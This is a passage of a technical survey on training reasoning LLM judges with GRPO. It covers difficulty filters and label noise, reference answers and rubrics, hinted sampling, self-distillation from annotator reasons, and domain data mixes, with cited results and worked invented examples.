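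*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling neglects hard prompts, because a fixed group size gives them little chance of a single success. It proposes sampling more on these prompts. At a pass rate of 0.05, a group of 8 rollouts contains both successes and failures 34% of the time, and a group of 32 does so 81% of the time. This seems sensible for a math policy, but it is riskier for a judge, because a pair on which the judge's verdict almost never matches the label may be mislabeled.

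### Do the filters help?

No published experiment appears to compare otherwise identical judges trained with and without a difficulty filter. The ablations in RIGHTDIFF change the reward but not the difficulty window. The DeepSeek-GRM ablations remove the whole imitation stage, so they can't isolate the filter's effect. Most of the evidence therefore comes from policies that solve math problems.

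In the best-known result, *DAPO* raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 math competition from 42 to 50 by adding dynamic sampling to four other changes. Dynamic sampling was added last, so its effect without the others is unknown. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight responses didn't improve accuracy and took considerably more computation. It suggests this is because the method may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave the bad ones. DAPO instead discards whole groups, so the two papers may have tested different procedures.

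*Scaf-GRPO* (2025) compared four selections of math problems, based on eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training problems | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 46.2 |
| Without those solved 8 times | 48.8 |
| Also without half of those solved 1 to 7 times | 50.9 |
| Only those never solved | 45.2 |

Removing the easiest problems helped, as the theory predicts. Removing half of the mixed problems helped further, even though these should be the most useful. This is probably because Scaf-GRPO gives the model hints on problems it can't solve, which makes some of them useful for training. A plain verdict reward provides no hints, so this result is a poor guide to the best mix for a judge.

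Difficulty may also affect what a model learns. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a math model on one problem at a time and examined its internal features. Problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for operations such as expanding and substituting. Easy problems encouraged short, recognition-style answers, and hard ones encouraged wordy filler. Training on a single problem is an extreme case, but the result for hard problems fits how GRPO works. When only one response in a group of eight succeeds, it gets a large advantage, which also reinforces any filler in it.

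A middling pass rate doesn't prevent a judge from reaching right verdicts for the wrong reasons, because it can succeed by guessing. Chen and colleagues trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter RIGHTDIFF judge with only the verdict reward. Its RewardBench score rose from 84.2 to 85.4, but its RM-Bench score fell from 73.5 to 71.8. The share of verdicts that were right without matching the reference evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. Surface cues may help a judge most on pairs it gets right about half the time, but without a comparison with training on unfiltered pairs, we can't tell whether selecting pairs by pass rate contributed to these results.

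Their full method also rewards a correct verdict more when its reasons match the reference evidence. It scored 86.1 and 76.1 on the two benchmarks, and the share of unsupported correct verdicts fell to 5.1%. A group of eight correct verdicts can still provide a training signal because their reasons differ. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if eight critiques score almost the same, tiny errors by the model that grades them can produce advantages as large as those for right and wrong verdicts.

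### How a difficulty window collects wrong labels

Selecting harder pairs can also bring in more wrong labels, because hard pairs tend to be mislabeled more often. Pan and colleagues note that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and *Curriculum-RLAIF* found more label noise among harder pairs.

Take an invented pool of 10,000 pairs. Each has a true label, which is a simplification for contested pairs. The judge's pass rate here is measured against that true label:

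- 9,000 pairs are clear. The judge is right 95% of the time, and 2% of the stored labels are wrong.
- 1,000 pairs are contested. The judge is right 50% of the time, and 40% of the stored labels are wrong.

The pool has 180 + 400 = 580 wrong labels, or about 6%. RIGHTDIFF's window keeps pairs with two to six matches to the stored label. A clear pair has a 5.7% chance of falling in that window, so about 515 clear pairs remain, 10 of them mislabelled. A contested pair has a 93% chance, so about 930 remain, 372 of them mislabelled. In total, 382 of the 1,445 selected pairs are mislabelled, or about 26%.

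A pair is equally likely to be selected whether its label is correct or reversed, because reversing a label turns six matches into two and five into three, and all of these counts fall inside the window. The error rate therefore stays at 2% among clear pairs and 40% among contested pairs. The overall rate rises because contested pairs grow from 10% of the pool to 64% of the selection.

Other rules give quite different results on the same pool, if the model that measures difficulty has these same pass rates:

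| Selection rule | Pairs kept | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 6% |
| Drop unanimous groups of 8 | 4,022 | 11% |
| Drop pairs matched 3 times out of 3 | 2,313 | 23% |
| Keep 2 to 6 matches out of 8 | 1,445 | 26% |
| Keep pairs missed on the first attempt | 1,112 | 33% |
| Keep 4 to 6 matches out of 8 | 1,106 | 22% |
| Keep 4 to 7 matches out of 8 | 3,601 | 7% |

The rules for DeepSeek-GRM and R1-Reward, in the third and fifth rows, keep nearly all the mislabelled clear pairs, because an accurate judge almost always disagrees with a reversed label. These figures don't estimate the errors in either group's real data, which would depend on how many of the labels were wrong before selection.

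The comparison with no filter also makes the window look somewhat worse than it is. GRPO already gives contested pairs more influence, since clear pairs mostly produce unanimous groups. When each pair is weighted by its average advantage size, wrong labels account for about 14% of the total weight in the unfiltered pool and 35% after the two-to-six window is applied.

### Telling a reversed label from a hard pair

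A pass rate of 0.2 can mean either that the label is right and the judge usually gets the pair wrong, or that the label is wrong and the judge usually gets the pair right. More rollouts can't distinguish the two cases, because both would produce the same verdicts, so outside information is needed.

Dropping pairs with low pass rates relies on a guess that these pairs are more often mislabelled or ambiguous than just difficult. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) makes the same guess when training policies, and discards problems that a strong model never solves. *LongZero* found that questions its models always failed were often defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values.

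In the invented pool, the judge's verdict matches the label at most once in eight rollouts for about 205 pairs, and 90% of these are mislabelled. If the pool also had 200 correctly labelled pairs that the judge gets wrong 95% of the time, perhaps because the better answer is much shorter, about 189 of them would join this group. More than half of the group's labels would then be right. Dropping the whole group would remove the pairs that could correct the judge's bias, although plain GRPO learns slowly from such pairs.

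Low cutoffs help even less with contested pairs. Keeping pairs with four to six matches lowers the share of wrong labels only from 26% to 22%, because when a judge guesses, it agrees with right and wrong labels equally often. Extending the range to seven matches lowers the share to 7%, but only by letting about 2,460 clear pairs back in. Of the contested pairs that remain, 40% are still mislabelled.

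A stronger model can help if it does better than guessing on those pairs. RIGHTDIFF filters pairs for agreement with a large Qwen model before applying the window, and STEP-GRM also uses this filter. Suppose a model is right on 98% of the clear pairs and 75% of the contested ones, with mistakes unrelated to the labels. Keeping only the pairs where it agrees with the label and then applying the two-to-six window leaves 1,006 pairs, with 9% of their labels wrong instead of 26%. If the model only guesses on contested pairs, the error rate on those pairs stays at 40%.

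For checkable pairs, an answer key can show whether a label is right, if the check itself is sound. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found that some public coding problems had faulty tests that failed correct programs. Filtering out problems with low pass rates, estimated from 16 attempts each, gave better results on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, after 100 training steps. A low pass rate is also an easy way to choose which pairs to recheck. In the invented pool, a person who reviewed only the 205 pairs with at most one match would find 184 wrong labels, nearly a third of the total.

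### Starting with easy pairs

A curriculum keeps the easy pairs but shows them to the judge before the hard ones. *VA-Judger* (2026), a judge of generated videos with sound, first imitates judgments on pairs from different models, where one clip is plainly better, and then on harder pairs. The first stage teaches the format and the scoring rubric, so that the second can focus on small differences. This ordering is for imitation, where even an easy pair provides a full written judgment to learn from, whereas most easy pairs would give no signal in GRPO.

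*Curriculum-RLAIF* also orders pairs from easy to hard when training scalar reward models. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that scalar reward models gained more from robust preferences than from ambiguous ones. But a scalar model keeps learning from an easy pair as long as training can widen the gap between the two scores, so neither paper shows that a GRPO judge should start with easy pairs.

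*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* argues against simply discarding close pairs, even though ordinary DPO does worse on them. The argument also applies to judges, because a strong policy will mostly produce close answers, and a judge trained only on obvious differences may be of little use to it. The case for keeping hard pairs is strongest when someone has confirmed their labels.

### Pass rates go out of date

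A filter applied before training selects pairs by how difficult they are for the judge at that point. If a pair's pass rate later rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance that a group of eight rollouts is all right or all wrong rises from 1% to 43%. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts whose rollouts were all right kept growing throughout training. RIGHTDIFF trained for 200 steps and STEP-GRM for 500 on pairs selected once, so their judges probably stopped learning from some of the pairs before the end.

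Dynamic sampling avoids this problem but takes more compute as the judge improves. If every pair had a pass rate of 0.99, training would have to sample about 13 groups for each mixed one. At that point, adding new pairs would help more than better filtering. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) takes an intermediate approach to training a policy. It filters part of the data with the model from before reinforcement learning and the remaining parts with later checkpoints.

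Later measurements could also expose wrong labels that the first one missed. Suppose training raises the judge's true pass rate on contested pairs from 0.5 to 0.8, and 40% of the labels on new contested pairs are wrong. If the judge's verdict matches a pair's label in two of eight attempts, the label is more than 99% likely to be wrong. If it matches in six, the label is less than 1% likely to be wrong. Before training, neither count would have helped identify wrong labels. The measurement has to use pairs the judge hasn't trained on, because it may have learned to repeat the wrong labels in its training data.

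## Reference answers and rubrics in the judge's prompt

Some recipes include extra text alongside the prompt and the two answers. This can be a reference answer, a rubric, a person's written reason for preferring one answer, or the label itself. The text goes either to the judge or only to a teacher, a model whose output the judge learns from. The teacher can be a larger model or a second copy of the judge.

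In an invented example, a user writes, "A coat costs $80. The shop takes 25% off, then another 10% off the reduced price. What do I pay? Answer in one sentence." Answer A, which is labeled the better answer, works through both discounts in three sentences and correctly gets $54. Answer B says in one sentence, "You pay $52, because 25% and 10% make 35% off."

Without a reference answer or rubric, the judge has to do the arithmetic itself. If it calculates 80 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 54, it will probably choose A. If it adds the percentages as B did, it will choose B and give a confident explanation.

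With the reference answer "$54", the judge only has to compare two numbers, so even a judge that is bad at percentages should see that B is wrong. But the reference doesn't specify how much the one-sentence limit matters.

A rubric could settle whether correctness or length matters more. Under the rubric "The price must be right; one sentence is preferred", a correct long answer beats a wrong short one, but the judge still has to work out the price. If the rubric instead puts the one-sentence limit first and makes it a strict requirement, the judge may choose B, the wrong short answer.

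| Added text | For this pair | Who usually sees it | What the judge must do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | "$54" | The judge | Solve the problem |
| Rubric | "The price must be right; one sentence is preferred" | The judge, or only a teacher | Decide what matters |
| Written reason | "B adds the discounts instead of applying them in turn" | Only a teacher | Find the decisive difference |
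| Label | "A is better" | Only a teacher | Reach a verdict from the answers |

### Judging with a reference answer

Checking an answer against a reference answer is a different task from judging it without one. *VerifyBench* (2025) is a benchmark for checking answers against a reference, but it also includes a prompt for judging without one. With that prompt, the judge sees only a math problem and a solution and has to decide whether the solution is correct.

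For DeepSeek-GRM, their 27-billion-parameter judge, Liu and colleagues measured the difference on PPE Correctness by adding the known right answer to the prompt at test time:

| Questions | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 64.8 | 98.2 |
| Math (MATH) | 68.8 | 97.5 |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 55.6 | 99.8 |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 50.1 | 86.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 59.8 | 75.9 |
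| Average | 59.8 | 91.6 |

The science and general-knowledge questions are multiple choice, so the judge can compare the chosen options. Even with the reference, it makes more mistakes on code and instruction following, where many different answers can be right and it has to read each one closely.

No published experiment appears to train a reasoning judge with reference answers and then test it without them, so the size of the drop in performance is unknown. It could be large, because a judge can earn nearly all the reward by comparing answers with the reference, without learning to solve the problems itself.

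References would also remove much of GRPO's training signal. If every math pair had a pass rate of 97.5%, about 82% of groups of eight rollouts would be unanimous, compared with about 5% at a pass rate of 68.8%. In practice, pass rates vary between pairs, which makes unanimous groups more common in both cases. Still, for checkable pairs, it seems better to use the answer key for the label and keep it out of the judge's prompt.

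The judge can instead be prompted to write its own reference, as in J1 and RM-R1. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds that this improves judging on questions the judge answers correctly and worsens it on the others. In the coat example, a judge that adds the percentages gets $52 and concludes that B is right. A supplied reference would correct this mistake only if the judge followed it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in references that conflicted with the judges' existing knowledge, and the judges often failed to follow them. This might help when a key is wrong, but it makes references less reliable when the judge is confident in a wrong answer.

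On open-ended prompts, a reference is only one of many good answers. According to *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), earlier judge prompts helped only modestly because they included a reference with little guidance on how to use it. The paper proposes asking the judge which answer comes closer to the reference in quality and content while still doing what the user asked. With another of its prompts, the judge picks the answer only by how similar it is to the reference in meaning and style. Using that second prompt for rewards seems risky, since a policy could lose points for a good answer that takes a different approach.

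*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied the information given to judges on seven benchmarks. A reference answer helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary removed most of the benefit of showing the judge the source article. The judge may have compared the summary with the reference instead of checking it against the article, though the result doesn't prove this.

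In the same work, a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the constraints the answers had to meet. On instruction following, the answers got worse with each round of revision. A judge that supplies rewards without seeing the user's full instructions could presumably do similar damage.

### Rubrics supplied with the data

Writing a good rubric for each of thousands of prompts would take experts a long time, so models write most of them. *Rubricon* (2026) describes how a model can write criteria from the prompt alone, derive them from feedback, break down a fixed list of qualities, or contrast better and worse answers.

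Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, use contrast:

1. Give a model the prompt, both answers and the label, and ask for a rubric that explains the preference. The rubric has "hard rules", which the prompt states outright, and "principles", which are more general qualities.
2. Have the same model judge the pair again with the rubric. Discard the rubric if the verdict doesn't match the label.
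3. Fine-tune one model to write such rubrics from the prompt alone, and another to judge pairs with a rubric.

The rubric writer receives the answers and the label when it makes the training data, but only the prompt when it is later used. Without the answers, it can't tailor the rubric to one of them, and the same rubric can serve for every answer to that prompt.

In one of their examples, the user asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. One answer is a single paragraph, and the other has several. Two judges without supplied rubrics preferred the longer answer, and one of them wrongly stated that both were within the limit. The judge with a rubric, which listed the limit as a hard rule, chose the shorter answer.

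The scores below come from this work. The average covers ten tests, many of them about following instructions. Two parts of RewardBench 2 are Precise IF, which tests whether an answer follows exact instructions, and Focus, which tests whether it stays on topic.

| Judge | RewardBench Chat | Precise IF | Focus | HelpSteer3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to write a rubric and judge | 74.2 | 8.1 | 44.0 | 60.8 | 57.7 |
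| Two fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 34.4 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no rubric | 89.6 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rubric from GPT-4.1 mini | 79.6 | 42.5 | 79.6 | 71.4 | 71.3 |

The 12.4-point gain for Qwen3-8B can't be credited to the rubrics alone, because fine-tuning also taught the second model to judge. The Gemini rows are a cleaner test, although the rubrics came from a different model. In those rows, adding rubrics raised the average by 6.4 points, mostly on tests of explicit requirements. Agreement with HelpSteer3's annotators rose by only 1.1 points, and accuracy on easy chat fell by 10 points. A rubric written from the prompt alone seems useful for checking whether an answer does what the user asked, but much less useful for predicting which of two acceptable answers people prefer.

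The comparison between supplied rubrics and those a judge writes itself also depends on the choice of benchmarks. On the ten tests, the fine-tuned pair beat the better 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, 70.1% to 61.7%. But Chen and colleagues' RIGHTDIFF paper lists the pair at 82.7% on the whole of RewardBench, behind that RM-R1 judge's 85.2%, and the two are nearly tied on RM-Bench.

*CDRRM* (2026) also builds rubrics by contrasting answers. A teacher gets a profile of each answer, writes a short rubric that best explains the difference, and keeps it only if a judgment made with the rubric matches the label. OpenRubrics also uses this check, but a useless rubric still passes half the time if the model guesses.

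Wrong labels can pass too, because the rubric's author has seen the label and tries to justify it. Suppose the label in the coat example were wrongly B. The rubric could say "The answer must be one sentence", which is a fair reading of the request. A judge that treats this as a hard rule will choose B, so the rubric passes and the mislabelled pair stays in the dataset.

### Rubrics the judge writes itself

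RM-R1 gets no rubric with its data. After sorting each prompt as reasoning or chat, it solves the problem or writes its own weighted rubric. It must also justify the weights and quote or summarize both answers as it compares them. Chen and colleagues tested the parts of this recipe on RewardBench with a 32-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
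| Before training | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| GRPO with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| GRPO with rubrics and sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| The same, after imitating a teacher | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

GRPO with a plain prompt accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Rubrics add 0.6 and sorting adds 0.7, but with about 3,000 test prompts, either gain could be due to chance. The category scores make the effect of sorting more believable, because most of it comes from a 2.1-point gain in reasoning, where solving the problem first should help.

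RM-R1 can sort a task into the wrong category. Its instructions put tasks that "require domain knowledge" under reasoning and "factual conversation" under chat, and a medical question fits both. RM-R1 sorted the sickle-cell question as chat, so it wrote a rubric with accuracy at the top instead of making its own list of symptoms. Such a list might have prevented its mistake about vision loss.

In the DeepSeek-GRM work, Liu and colleagues have the judge write its own criteria, which they call "principles", after reading the prompt and the answers. Without this step, the judge's average score over four benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

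The researchers had earlier tried giving principles to untrained judges. GPT-4o's accuracy on Chat Hard was 75.9% with its own principles and 76.1% without them. With principles that GPT-4o had written and the researchers had filtered, it scored 77.8%, and the smaller Gemma 2 27B rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. But the filter kept only principles that had led to the correct verdict on the same test pairs, so the principles carried some information about the labels. The filtered scores show what well-chosen principles might achieve, but a judge in use couldn't select principles this way.

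Principles written by the trained DeepSeek-GRM raised GPT-4o to 78.1%, a fairer result because DeepSeek-GRM didn't need the test labels to write them. DeepSeek-GRM scored 77.0% with the filtered principles and 78.3% with its own. The differences are small, but they give no reason to replace a trained judge's own criteria with another model's.

### Labels as hints

Before GRPO, many judges learn to imitate written judgments. The simplest way to collect these is to have a model judge each pair without seeing the label, then discard the judgments that reach the wrong verdict. This rarely works on hard pairs. If the model is right 10% of the time, three attempts produce at least one usable judgment only 27% of the time.

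For DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues also sampled one judgment per pair with the best answer named in the prompt, which they call hinted sampling. For pairs from HelpSteer2, they used the recorded strength of the preference as the hint. They kept a hinted judgment if its scores agreed with the label.

The hinted judgments sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. A model told that A is right can write "B makes an error in its calculation" without solving the problem or looking for the error. A judge trained to imitate this learns to call an answer wrong before checking it, and without the hint it has no basis for choosing which one. A judgment written without the hint may be a lucky guess, but the model had to base it on the answers themselves.

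Hinted judgments still helped somewhat. After the imitation stage, the judge averaged 68.8 with both hinted and unhinted judgments, 68.0 without the hinted ones, 67.4 without the unhinted ones and 66.1 without either. GRPO then raised the version with both to 69.9 and the version with neither to 68.7, so the loss from the missing imitation shrank from 2.7 points to 1.2.

RM-R1's imitation stage relies on the label even more. Chen and colleagues had strong models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write about 8,700 explanations of why the labelled answer was better. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate these explanations averaged 79.2 over three benchmarks, compared with 76.6 for one trained on the same pairs to output only the verdict. Explanations written to fit a known verdict can apparently teach a judge useful criteria and habits, even if some are rationalizations.

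### Hiding the answers and rewarding the evidence

RIGHTDIFF tries to get explanations that aren't written to fit a verdict. Chen and colleagues never show the label to their teacher, a large Qwen model, and they hide the full answers while it writes the rubric:

1. The teacher lists the differences between the answers, quotes the relevant passages, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
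2. It writes a rubric from the prompt and this list alone.
3. It reads the answers again and decides which is better on each criterion, or calls a tie. It can't change the rubric at this point.
4. It weighs these decisions and picks a winner.

The researchers then discard the example if the winner doesn't match the label or a quotation doesn't appear in the answer. Hiding the answers makes it harder for the teacher to build a rubric around a favorite, but still possible, because the teacher has already read both answers to make the list and can still see the quotations. Chen and colleagues don't report a version where the teacher could see the full answers while writing the rubric, so the benefit of hiding them is unknown. The finished judge writes all four parts in one pass with both answers in view.

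The material differences and their criteria form a stored list of evidence, which is used to compute part of the reward in GRPO. A second model compares the judge's claims with the list and scores each match from 0 to 1. The reward is the sum of these scores divided by the number of stored items if the verdict is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the list has four items. A judge that reaches the right verdict, fully matches two items, and half-matches a third earns (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.625. Two rules limit cheating. Each claim can match only one item, so a vague remark can't count several times. And because the list has four items, only the judge's first four claims count, so writing more can't raise its score.

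Both rules seem to help. Without the limit on claims, the 8-billion-parameter judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, and its RM-Bench score was 75.2 instead of 76.1. Without one-to-one matching, the score was 74.5. Adding the evidence score to the verdict reward, instead of multiplying the two, gave a score of 74.0, perhaps because a judge could then earn credit for plausible claims even when its verdict was wrong.

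On pairs from HelpSteer3 where annotators agreed, the full method chose the preferred answer 77.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for training on verdicts alone. It also recovered 79.6% of the core reference evidence, compared with 54.1%. The gap in evidence recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the reward trains the judge to match evidence that a Qwen model put into this form, and another Qwen model prepared the evidence for the test. A judge gets no reward for picking the right answer for a good reason that is missing from the reference evidence, so it may learn to overlook what the teacher overlooks, as well as learning the teacher's insights.

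### Learning from written reasons

The verdict reward ignores the short reasons that HelpSteer3's annotators wrote for their preferences. In September 2026, Hong and colleagues proposed training on these reasons by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has more information:

1. The judge reads the prompt and both answers, and writes a judgment as usual.
2. A second copy, the teacher, gets the same material plus the annotator's reason. It writes nothing. At each position in the judge's text, it calculates how likely every possible next token is.
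3. Training moves the judge's own probabilities toward the teacher's at each position.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over all positions. It is 0 when the two sets are identical. No term in the loss compares the verdict with the label, so the preference affects the judge only through the reason.

The extra detail matters most where the judge names its criteria. In one example, the judge assigned a probability of 0.83 to "originality" as the next criterion for a story. The annotator's reason stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher shifted probability toward words such as "correctness" and "fidelity". Passages that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the sample's tokens but 44.4% of the loss.

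This differs from hinted sampling because the judge never imitates text that someone wrote with the answer in view. But the teacher's probabilities still depend on the reason, so they may favor a claim that the judge couldn't have supported by itself. Hong and colleagues mention that self-distillation is known to cause hallucination and to make training unstable in models that produce long reasoning. They tested only models that don't reason at length, to keep the judge efficient to run.

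They improved the results by ignoring most positions. For each position they calculate

ΔH = H(judge) − H(teacher)

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. ΔH is positive if the reason makes the teacher more certain of the next token and negative if it makes the teacher consider more options. They drop the 70% of positions with the highest ΔH. Their explanation is that the dropped positions teach the judge to memorize one name for a criterion, while the others keep several suitable criteria available.

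The comparison below uses a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The baseline is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Test | Dr. GRPO | Self-distillation | With 70% of positions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| RM-Bench, math | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| RewardBench 2, math | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
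| RewardBench 2, safety | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

The gains are in chat and factuality, where a judge has to decide what matters. Judging from the percentages, the loss in math is only six questions out of 183. Safety fell by 18 out of 450, but it rose by 5.3 points with a 4-billion-parameter model, so neither safety result is a reliable guide. At that size, the average rose from 76.1 with Dr. GRPO to 79.0.

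Dropping a random 70% of positions gave the larger model a score of 79.6, so the choice of positions matters. Hong and colleagues' explanation for this is still tentative. The trained judge uses a wider range of criteria when they drop the positions with high ΔH, but this doesn't prove that the wider range caused the higher scores.

Short human reasons also worked better than long rubrics. For every pair, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a rubric that was on average 7.7 times as long as the annotator's reason. The 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 77.7 with these rubrics and 79.0 with the reasons. The annotators had named what decided the choice, whereas a rubric also lists criteria that both answers may satisfy.

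STEP-GRM similarly gives a reference rubric to the teacher, which is a copy of the judge. The teacher reassesses the judge's text with the rubric, and training gives more weight to tokens that the rubric makes more likely. A separate model also checks the judge's decision on each criterion during training without seeing its final verdict, so the judge can't earn full reward by rating the response it chose as better on every criterion. In use, the judge writes its own rubric.

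On HelpSteer3's validation pairs, the 8-billion-parameter judge chose the preferred answer 76.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% when training left out the reference rubric and 74.9% when it used only the verdict reward. The judge's decisions on single criteria were right 58.6% of the time before GRPO and 65.8% after it, but training with only the verdict reward lowered this to 54.3%.

These accuracies may all be too high. Hong and colleagues found that, after ties, duplicates and non-English pairs were removed, about 918 of the roughly 1,553 remaining validation pairs were exact copies of training pairs. Unless Chen and colleagues removed the copies, their judges may have trained on some of the pairs they were later tested on.

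## Mixing chat, math, code and safety data

Most judges have to compare answers to many kinds of request, so most recipes combine data from several domains. When researchers give the share of math in a mix, the figure can mean any of three things:

- the share of pairs, or how much of the stored dataset is math
- the sampling weight, or how many of the examples drawn during training are math
- the share of mixed groups, or how many of the GRPO groups that contain both verdicts are math

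Only mixed groups give the verdict reward anything to work with, so the last figure is the closest to what the judge learns from. The three can be far apart. Take an invented dataset with four domains, each drawn equally often. For simplicity, every pair in a domain has the same pass rate, and the judge samples eight rollouts per pair:

| Domain | Share of pairs | Sampling weight | Judge's pass rate | Groups that are mixed | Share of all mixed groups |
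|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40% | 25% | 0.65 | 97% | 40% |
| Math | 40% | 25% | 0.97 | 22% | 9% |
| Code | 10% | 25% | 0.75 | 90% | 37% |
| Safety | 10% | 25% | 0.95 | 34% | 14% |

Math has four times as many pairs as code but produces a quarter as many mixed groups, because the judge already gets most math pairs right. Even the last column overstates how much the judge can learn from some domains, since wrong labels and pairs where the judge can only guess also produce mixed groups, and chat has many of both.

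The shares also change as the judge improves. With dynamic sampling, which replaces unanimous groups, the last column is the actual make-up of each batch. Over time, more of the updates come from examples the judge still gets wrong or can't predict.

### The published mixes

| Judge | Pairs | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | 22,000 | 77% WildChat prompts, 23% math |
| TIR-Judge | 26,000 | 29% math, 15% UltraInteract, 14% general reasoning, 13% checkable instructions, 29% other, including helpfulness, code and safety |
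| Mix-GRM | 30,000 | Chat, science, code, math, safety and instruction following |
| RM-R1 | 73,000 | 66% reasoning, 25% chat, 9% safety |
| Reward Reasoning Model | 420,000 | 43% checkable questions, 19% Skywork-80K, 38% Tülu 3 prompts |

DeepSeek-GRM used 237,000 examples for reinforcement learning, after an imitation stage with more than a million.

The domain names in such a table are approximate. J1's WildChat prompts probably come from a subset that a model had classified as reasoning, so its 77% is not all casual conversation. RM-R1's shares match a count by source. Chen and colleagues combined 10,000 math pairs, 8,000 code pairs and a cleaned part of Skywork-80K. Counting the math, the code and all of the largest Magpie source as reasoning gives the 66%. About half of the Magpie pairs in Skywork-80K are math problems. If that is also true of this source, and the other half are ordinary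 requests, the reasoning share is closer to 46%.

*Reward Reasoning Model* shows how far sampling weights can depart from dataset sizes. Guo and colleagues drew examples for their 32-billion-parameter judge in a ratio of 5:1:1:1 from Skywork-80K, Tülu 3's preference data, the pairs that GPT-4o labelled for them, and the checkable pairs. Suppose training draws 420,000 examples in total, as many as there are pairs:

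| Source | Pairs | Sampling weight | Examples drawn | Draws per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-80K | 80,000 | 5/8 | 262,500 | 3.3 |
| Tülu 3 preferences | 80,000 | 1/8 | 52,500 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o's labels | 80,000 | 1/8 | 52,500 | 0.66 |
| Checkable pairs | 180,000 | 1/8 | 52,500 | 0.29 |

Each Skywork pair appears about 11 times as often as each checkable pair. Although the checkable pairs are the largest part of the dataset, most would never appear in a run of this length. The 7-billion-parameter judge trained on a 5:1:1 mix that excluded them, so Skywork-80K supplied 71% of its examples.

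The larger judge may still have seen a lot of math. Magpie makes up 73% of Skywork-80K, so if half of Magpie is math, about 23% of the judge's examples were math problems labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. That is nearly twice the share of examples labelled from an answer key. To get more reliable math labels, the researchers could have raised the weight of pairs they already had.

### Does math data help with chat?

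The cleanest comparison of domains is still the one between the two versions of EvalPlanner trained on 2,500 math pairs and 2,500 WildChat pairs. Saha and colleagues used direct preference optimization on the judge's own written judgments, so the result may not carry over exactly to GRPO. These are the full RewardBench scores:

| Training pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
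| None (Llama 3.1 70B) | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| 2,500 math | 98.6 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 93.4 | 90.5 |
| 2,500 WildChat | 98.3 | 82.9 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 90.6 |
| 2,500 of each | – | – | – | – | 92.3 |

Math pairs and WildChat pairs both helped in every category, and each helped most in its own domain. The 3.1-point gap on Chat Hard amounts to about 14 test pairs and could be due to chance. The 4.1-point gap on reasoning is less likely to be, since that category has about 1,400 pairs.

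The version trained on both kinds of pairs did better than the versions trained on only one. It also had twice as many pairs, but the number of pairs doesn't seem to matter much here. When Saha and colleagues went from 5,000 pairs to the full 22,000 in a single round of training, the average rose only from 92.3 to 92.5. So variety probably explains part of the gain of almost two points from combining the domains. Training a version on 5,000 WildChat pairs would have settled whether it does.

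A model trained on math pairs to give only a verdict averaged 86.2, a gain of about two points. A version trained on the same pairs to write out plans and judgments gained more than six. The skill that carries over from math to chat may therefore have little to do with math. Math pairs seem to be good practice at judging carefully, partly because their labels are reliable.

TIR-Judge, which can run Python code, is the only judge trained by reinforcement learning with a published comparison of data mixes. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and colleagues report that judges trained only on chat or only on reasoning transferred poorly to other tasks, and that judges trained on the full mix generalized better. They attribute the poor transfer largely to a shortage of prompts that call for a tool. That explanation makes sense for chat-only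 training but less so for reasoning-only training, where code is often useful. It also doesn't apply to the many judges that can't run code.

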